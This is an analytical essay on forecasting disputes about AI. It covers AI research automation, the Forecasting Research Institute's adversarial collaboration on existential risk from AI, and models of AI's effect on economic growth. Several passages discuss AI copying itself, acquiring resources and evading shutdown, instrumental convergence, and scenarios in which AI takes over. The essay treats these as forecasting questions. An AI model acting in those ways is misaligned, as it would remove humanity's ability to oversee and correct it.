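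AI's success in mathematics fits the first half of that argument, because proofs are easy for a computer to verify. It fits the second half less well. Finding a proof that mathematicians had missed for 80 years takes ideas, and AI's work on fluids and quantum computing makes it harder to describe the exceptions as narrow.

Narayanan's claim about economic effects is unaffected. His example is medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, so even if an AI found a cure tomorrow, no one could prove by 2029 that the cure works. A better version of the forecast would have separated fields by how long it takes to check a result. The two sides might then have disagreed about chemistry or biology, where experiments take days or months and it matters how much of the work AI can do by simulation.

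### The metrics they promised

The authors announced at the end of the joint essay that they were working together on metrics to show which of their two futures is arriving, but they don't seem to have published any together since. Narayanan and Kapoor had separately planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They also argue, in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, that long, realistic tests can measure some of what benchmarks miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a separate proposal from March 2026, starts with performance on research tasks. It recommends reporting AI's results next to those of humans, along with time horizons at several success rates.

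The closest thing to a test that could distinguish the two views comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's side. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

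The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents proposed ideas much like the original authors' and then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They also spent less than half of their budgets, although other AI had reviewed the papers in dozens of rounds and never accepted either one. They mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

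The study tested only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, have a public stake in the result, and nobody who wrote AI 2027 took part. But the failures were substantial, and they resemble the useless tests that models designed for METR's researchers. A more serious limitation is that newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

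The test is most useful if someone repeats it. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then having ideas and finally setting a direction. They suggest that the time AI takes to climb each rung could help predict when it will reach the top. In mid-2026, agents could do the engineering but had poor judgement about experiments and direction. If agents' papers become publishable within a year or so, progress on the upper rungs is fast, as Kokotajlo's group expects. If the papers' scores stay low while benchmark results keep improving, the bottleneck is real. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models.

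Such a test can settle only part of the dispute. In his July keynote, Narayanan accepted that companies could achieve some form of self-improvement in the laboratory, perhaps by making AI much faster and more efficient, but he denied that this would automatically produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. In September 2025 he and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, so he seems to have moved closer to Kokotajlo's group on the rate of progress while keeping his view of the effects. Evidence about the effects would have to come from elsewhere, such as how much new data an AI that is good at AI research needs before it is useful in medicine or manufacturing.

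In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, again moved its forecasts earlier, this time by about a year and a half for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This threshold is close to strong AGI, except that the AI doesn't have to be faster or cheaper than people. The group now also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and thinks progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates research. It might therefore no longer sign the statement that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

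Narayanan still thinks humanlike AI is a very long way off, partly because of creativity, and expects the economic transformation to take decades. The two sides may therefore now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025. If a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, it should be able to turn an unpublished research question into a paper that the original authors would accept.

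## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The AI 2027 team and their opponents gave hardly any probabilities in their joint essay, so it was hard to see where they differed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had already run a study that asked for a probability at every step. It paid 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity by 2100 to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that very few participants changed their minds, and that the best question they found would close only about 5% of the typical gap between their forecasts. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

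The study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other, but neither group changed the other's views much. The two groups often agreed about AI's near future, a pattern that Carlini's group also found in 2025.

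### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Eleven of the participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had given extinction from AI a chance below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the institute expected them to give a chance above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The institute chose the two groups because their views were far apart, so the gap between them does not show how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

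The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse after which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had more to read, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together.

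| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. They would probably have learned this without the study. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one changed theirs to correct a typing error.

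Small changes are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them: about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run new studies together, whereas the 2023 participants could only exchange arguments, because no experiment can show what AI will have done by 2100.

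### How much a crux would teach one person

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. For each crux, participants gave the chance of C and the chance of U if C happens. The researchers then worked out the chance of U if C doesn't happen from the rule that the two cases must average out to the person's present forecast:

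P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C).

One of their examples is a forecaster called Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower her forecast to 15.7% if AI doesn't do this.

The value of information is how much Alice expects the answer to change her forecast. The simplest version would average the two changes in percentage points, but the researchers used a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities. A move from p to q counts as

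D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10, and the value of information is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

For Alice, the rise to 28% scores 0.0080 and the fall to 15.7% scores 0.0027. The value of the crux is the average of these scores, weighted by 35% and 65%, which is 0.0045. A perfect oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 2% as much.

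That score is typical of the best cruxes. The table gives the median share of an oracle's value for some of them.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Have two major powers officially been at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Have evaluators found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
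| Does the median superforecaster from the tournament give AI extinction at least a 5% chance? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Do top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

(Alignment researchers study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.) Each camp would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. If people who reason as you do have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too.

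Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both camps. One was whether US economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the government would require companies to test AI before deploying it. Individuals found better cruxes than these medians suggest. The best question for the median concerned participant was worth 5.3% of an oracle, and the best for the median sceptic 9.5%.

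The sceptics couldn't consistently expect any question to move them far. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can give at most a 10% chance that their forecast will ever reach 1%, because a higher chance would already put their present forecast above 0.1%. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters, the second worse than the first. But the sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no value of information.

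### How much a crux would narrow a gap

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. It uses the same logarithmic measure in both directions, so the disagreement between forecasts p and q is

J(p, q) = D(p, q) + D(q, p).

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the crux:

VOD = J now − [w × J if C + (1 − w) × J if not C].

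Here w combines the two people's probabilities of C by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they expect to converge, and a negative result means they expect to move apart.

The strongest crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Counting both its short and long versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The researchers call the two people in the median pair Blake and Yael.

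| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes w about 22%. The average disagreement afterwards is 0.466, so the crux closes 0.026 of 0.493, or 5.35% of the gap. In plain percentage points, the gap shrinks by about one point, from 22.7 to 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, which is what remains after taking 5.35% off 22.7.)

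Evaluators probably won't find the abilities, in which case Yael would become less worried and move closer to Blake's view. If they do find them, the two would end up further apart. Blake's view would barely change in either case.

This measure also has a limit that matters for interpreting the 5%, because a crux can score above zero only if two people disagree about how likely it is. Consistent forecasters expect, on average, to end up where they started, so if Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap between them could not have shrunk, whatever they thought the finding meant. In the researchers' example of a nearly perfect crux, two people agree completely about what explosive growth by 2030 would imply, but one gives it a 1% chance and the other 44%. The score therefore measures disagreement about what will happen by 2030, much of which is rate disagreement.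 It doesn't measure how much a crux would resolve a conditional-effects disagreement, even if that disagreement makes up most of the gap.

Some cruxes would increase the disagreement between the camps. The question about alignment researchers would widen the gap for its median pair by 10%. Riley, who was at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so they expected to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

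Success in mathematics would hardly affect the main dispute. One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned camp 10%. Assuming AI did this, the median sceptic forecast a 0.12% risk and the median concerned participant 20%, the same as the camps' medians at the end of the study.

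### Problems with the crux questions

People can interpret the same crux very differently. Evading deactivation might mean renting servers from several companies so that some copies survive, or breaking into guarded data centres, which is much harder. A sceptic called James pointed out that a model could have all three abilities in a weak, "Yes, but only barely" form. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a model with alarming abilities, while a sceptic imagines one that only technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react identically to the same event.

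Members of the concerned camp also disagreed among themselves about whether a yes would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others thought it would be reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030, with time left to respond.

The answers changed a good deal with the time people spent on them. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider the question about two escalating disasters, their median forecast assuming a yes was 37%, which was above their original forecast. When they had an hour, it was 17%, slightly below the original, perhaps because they had more time to think about how governments would respond. One participant's forecast assuming a yes was 90% and another's was 6%. With eleven people in a camp, the median of such varied answers could easily shift, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain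 the order of many of the cruxes.

The 5% figure also applies to only one crux at a time. Several surprising results together might close more of the gap, but adding the separate scores wouldn't show how much, because the results are correlated. An AI that evades shutdown, for example, is also more likely to write better AI without being asked. The institute's later survey on AI's economic effects avoided part of this problem by asking about whole scenarios of progress.

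### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement: the camps didn't understand each other, they expected different events by 2030, they expected different events later, or they reasoned differently about the future in general.

Misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a reader commenting under *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned camp's list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

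That argument matters because it reverses the sceptics' favourite one. A concerned participant called Teshi described how sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction, multiply their probabilities and get a low risk. Concerned people do the same with the steps that lead to survival and get a low chance of surviving. With four steps at even odds, the first calculation gives a 6% risk of extinction and the second gives 94%. The sceptics may have understood this argument but not thought it one of the best. Still, the researchers call their evidence "moderate" in the results and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

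Different expectations for 2030 explain little of the gap, judging by the cruxes, although a better question may exist that nobody thought of.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that sceptics and concerned participants reasoned differently. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. Each group also gave little or no weight to the authorities the other trusted.

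Readers of the results questioned whether this is a general difference in worldview. One said the concerned camp might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which could be special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same people arguing about another subject, as Rosenberg and colleagues propose.

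### Timing and what AI would do

The best-supported explanation is that the camps had different long-term expectations. They might have expected the same events at different times, or expected AI to do different things.

Both camps thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each camp's risk forecast by these figures gives a rough probability of catastrophe once it exists, about 23% for the concerned camp and 0.13% for the sceptics. Swapping the camps' forecasts for capable AI would barely change either camp's overall risk forecast, so nearly all of the gap comes from disagreement about the effects of such AI once it exists.

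That calculation ignores when in the century the AI arrives. A forecaster who expects it in 2035 leaves 65 years for something to go wrong, and one who expects it in 2095 leaves five. The sceptics thought that time mattered. James said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Asked when AI would replace people as the main influence on the future, the concerned camp gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave a median of 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

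The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long wait. The last 5% of tasks might include many important ones, as with self-driving cars. AI might need robots to gain control of physical resources, and the robots would take longer. People might also decide not to use the AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned camp. Concerned participants replied that AI could act through people and computer networks without robots, and that human-level AI would soon produce something far more capable. Much of this disagreement is about thresholds, because the sceptics thought superhuman performance in 95% of domains would not be enough to make AI dangerous.

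The researchers also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The camps' forecasts for these outcomes as a whole were much closer together.

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
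| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

How much of the gap is about timing depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. When it is measured as a ratio, a wider definition of disaster removes most of it, and the longer period removes most of the rest. In percentage points, the wider definition makes the gap larger, and only the longer period narrows it.

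The camps placed the risk in different centuries. The concerned camp gave a bad outcome a 3% chance between 2100 and 2200 and a 1% chance between 2200 and 3000, while the sceptics gave 12% and 20%. (These are medians of answers to separate questions, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.) A sceptic might therefore accept much of the concerned camp's story if it were set a few hundred years later.

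But the similar totals could cover different events. For the period before 2100, the concerned camp's median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned camp, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being. Over a thousand years, then, the concerned camp may mostly expect extinction, while the sceptics mostly expect a large drop in well-being. Asking both camps for the chance of extinction alone by 3023 would show whether they agree about what AI would do.

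The sceptics' main argument about extinction concerned AI's goals more than dates. They thought an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and that few would require killing everyone. The concerned camp answered that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and stop people from interfering, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On this view, an AI whose only goal was to add money to a bank account could still be deadly. The sceptics accepted that this was possible, but wanted to see it happen in real systems before they called it likely. That helps explain why the question about evaluating shutdown and replication was one of the few that interested both camps.

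All these long-range figures deserve caution. Even in geopolitics, most of the evidence of forecasting skill comes from forecasts no more than two years ahead, and many participants stressed how speculative their answers were.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In a comment on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a reader called Ryan estimated that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the risk he saw from an AI takeover. In one of his scenarios, AI seizes control and kills billions of people, but leaves some alive and gives them a tiny share of its resources. The economy grows quickly and the population never falls below a million, so this would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

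If all the concerned participants had thought like Ryan, their forecasts would have understated their worry by a factor of four. The researchers replied that advisers from the concerned side had accepted the definition, and that the gap remained large when they asked about the deaths of 60% of humanity. Their reply addresses the objection about extreme wording but not the one about takeover, since AI could take control without killing anyone. At least one participant seems to have drawn Ryan's distinction during the study, and lowered a forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover.

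The question about AI displacing humans was meant to cover takeover, but Ryan found it ambiguous. People might hand decisions to AI advisers that serve them well, or gradually merge with machines, and either could count as displacement. The researchers agreed that the question was "highly imperfect", but still thought the 405-year gap between the medians reflected a real difference in the camps' expectations of the future. That is hard to dispute, though the wording may account for some of the gap.

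"Sceptic" is a misleading label, because several of the sceptics considered their own forecasts alarmingly high. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People whose probability estimates differ a hundredfold can still want the same policies.

### Scoring the tournament in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. For four of these, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

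| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. This is good evidence that the experts judged the rate of progress better, but it is weaker than four independent successes would be, because the same advances in language models drove all four results.

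*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters performed about equally well across the 38 questions, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

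The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy with their forecasts of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test covered accuracy on every topic, so a participant could score well by being right about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. Accuracy on AI alone might be more relevant, but the four AI questions were closely related and too few to rank anyone.

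Even if the experts' forecasts of AI progress proved clearly right, most of the dispute about catastrophe would remain. The sceptics of 2023 already gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100, and they gave catastrophe a low probability because of what they thought would happen after that. Faster progress should worry them somewhat, since many of them relied on 2100 being too soon for a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence about what goals the AI will have.

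More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, as do most of the cruxes. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

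## Growth forecasts from 0.1% to 30% a year

Most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to economic growth, while most AI insiders expect it to add 3 to 30. The economist Tom Cunningham, who collected these forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), argues that the gap comes from different expectations of what AI will be able to do, and that the two groups' economics is much the same. If he is right, this dispute is the reverse of the one in the 2023 study of AI risk, where both camps expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about its effects.

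Karger and colleagues test this claim with a survey that asks about capabilities and growth separately. Anyone can also test it by changing the assumptions in the published models one at a time.

### What the figures measure

A longer draft of the collection lists 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025. The lowest is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. The two highest are in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Suh, and *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of the world economy. Others come from Goldman Sachs, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

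| Forecast | Added growth a year, as listed | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | US total factor productivity |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points | US total factor productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | US output per worker |
| BIS | 2.5 points | GDP, assuming that productivity grows 1.5 points faster |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 points | All growth in output, once AI can do every task |
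| GATE | 30 points | All growth in world output by 2035 |

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. When it rises, firms also invest more, so output per worker rises about 1.5 times as much, according to the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. That would turn Acemoglu's 0.07 points into about 0.1. The last two rows give total growth instead of added growth. Without AGI, Korinek and Suh's economy grows by about 2% a year, so the added growth is nearer 16 points than 18. These corrections are small compared with the gap between the forecasts.

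Mixing up time periods matters more. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers, puts the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts at 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's gain over ten years, 0.71%, with Korinek's growth in a single year. The difference per year is about 250-fold.

The two highest figures are also conditional forecasts. Korinek and Suh work out what would happen if AI could do everything within 20 years or within 5, without saying how likely either is. Ege Erdil, who helped build GATE, told Cunningham's readers that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. In his debate with Barnett, he estimated that even 5% growth was about 35 years away. Listing these conditional results next to Acemoglu's prediction makes the forecasters seem further apart than they are.

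### A small share of tasks and a modest saving

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which covers cost savings in part of an economy. For small changes, the gain in overall productivity is roughly the size of that part multiplied by the saving. According to Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu starts with the 20% of US tasks that an earlier study considered exposed to AI. Firms find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and they save 27% of the labour cost on each. The published result implies that labour makes up about 57% of the total cost:

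0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years.

Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. AI may save less on tasks that depend on context, such as diagnosing a patient.

The 20% is an assumption about the rate of progress. It comes from a 2023 study, so the calculation leaves little room for AI to learn new kinds of work by 2034. The 23% and the 27% describe the effects of a given level of capability, but both would rise with better AI, which would make more tasks worth automating and save more on each.

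Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's result. This supports Cunningham's view that economists can share a theory and still give very different forecasts. The differences aren't all about capability, since two of the three main inputs concern costs and adoption. Agreement among the low forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, because the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, both reuse the 23% figure.

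This formula can't produce growth of 30% a year, even with extreme inputs. If firms saved 27% of the labour cost on every task in the economy, productivity would rise by 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. The formula is meant for small changes and leaves out the effects of reinvesting the gains. An economist who expected AI to do all human work would therefore need a different model.

### When machines can do every task

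In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computation they require. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those below a limit that rises over time. Output depends on all the tasks together, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Korinek and Suh use 0.5.

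In the scenario without AGI, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows at 1% / (1 − 0.5) = 2%. Growth stays modest because there are always some tasks left that need people, and the number of people is fixed.

Once machines can do everything, this limit disappears. A new machine is then as good as a new worker at any task, and the economy can keep building machines. Each unit of capital produces A = 0.5 units of output a year, however much capital there already is. With depreciation δ of 10% a year, an impatience rate ρ of 4%, and a parameter η of 2 for how much people dislike uneven consumption, long-run growth is

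(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18% a year.

The speed of AI progress doesn't appear in this formula, so full automation after 5 years leads to the same 18% growth as full automation after 20, only sooner. The result depends heavily on inputs that describe the economy, such as the saving rate. The formula implies that people save 56% of output, which makes capital grow by 0.56 × 0.5 = 28% a year before depreciation and 18% after it. If they saved 27%, roughly the world's present rate according to *GATE*, growth would be only 3.5%. People might well save more if capital earned 40% a year after depreciation, but that is a claim about how people behave rather than about AI.

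Korinek and Suh also show what could change the conclusion. Growth eventually stops if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals or land, but it can keep accelerating if AI also automates innovation.

Korinek's work is good evidence for Cunningham's view. In 2023 he wrote another forecast with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, in which AI makes office and other cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cunningham lists its result as 2.8 percentage points a year. Korinek thus forecasts moderate growth when he assumes AI assists workers, and very fast growth when he assumes it replaces them.

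### GATE and its assumptions

GATE models the path of automation instead of assuming one. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase the computing power available to AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more AI workers for each task. This raises output, and the economy invests part of it in more AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. They also ran a version in which workers can't move to other tasks, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and AI companies capture only part of the value they create. In this version, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

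With its default settings, the model gives growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They take this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, but accept that investors may know about obstacles that the model leaves out. For instance, the model has no explicit delay while firms adopt AI and doesn't treat robotics separately. It also leaves out productivity gains from using AI in research outside AI, which would make growth faster.

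| Assumption | Acemoglu | Korinek and Suh | GATE | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% over the next decade | All, after 5 or 20 years | Most, within two decades | Rate |
| Limits on use | Only 23% of those tasks are worth automating | None | Optional | Effect |
| Gain on each task | 27% of labour cost | Machines replace workers and multiply | Machines replace workers and multiply | Effect |
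| Elasticity of substitution | Not needed for small changes | 0.5 | About 0.6 | Effect |
| Investment | Left out | 56% of output in the long run | $25 trillion in AI in 2025 | Effect |
| Result | Productivity | Output | World output | Measure |

The largest difference is in the first row, as Cunningham argues. But most of the rows concern effects, and it would be hard to change only the first one. Acemoglu's formula does not account for growth in the number of machines, so using GATE's assumptions about capabilities in it would not reproduce GATE's growth forecast.

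### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect even very capable AI to raise growth slowly. They argue that tasks are "weak links", meaning that the economy needs all of them, so the slowest ones limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

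Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then multiplies by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive programmers would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work is perhaps a third of GDP. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19% (they give 18%).

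"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition, because it leaves the replaced workers idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent rises to 1 / (1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger output becomes, using the elasticities from three of the models.

| | σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | σ = 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | σ = 0.606 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a third of the work, workers stay idle | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
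| AI does a third of the work, workers move | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| AI does three-quarters, workers stay idle | 1.8 | 4 | 8.4 |
| AI does three-quarters, workers move | 7.2 | 16 | 34 |

(GATE applies its elasticity only to labour, so the last column isn't what the whole model would give.)

Each row assumes the same AI, so the figures in a row differ only because of different assumptions about its economic effects. When AI does three-quarters of the work, the highest figure is nearly five times the lowest. This is a disagreement about economics, and evidence on it is limited. *GATE* takes its value from the middle of a range of estimates for whole economies, 0.45 to 0.87. All of that range is above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for individual tasks.

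Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth with AI that helps produce ideas as well as goods. In one version, machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, the past rate across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve by 9.5% a year, the past rate in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless people remain essential for some tasks.

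Both versions use the same elasticity and differ mainly in how fast machines improve, which fits Cunningham's argument well. Bayesian Investor, who criticizes the paper in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), also disagrees with it largely about speed. He cites 13% growth by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, presumably from a later version, but expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

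### Will AI learn the slow tasks?

One reply to the weak-links argument is that AI will eventually do the slow tasks too. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, long-run growth depends on whether it does. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if people remain essential for even 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower version of the simulations, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so economists could not tell from the next few decades of GDP figures which one the economy was on.

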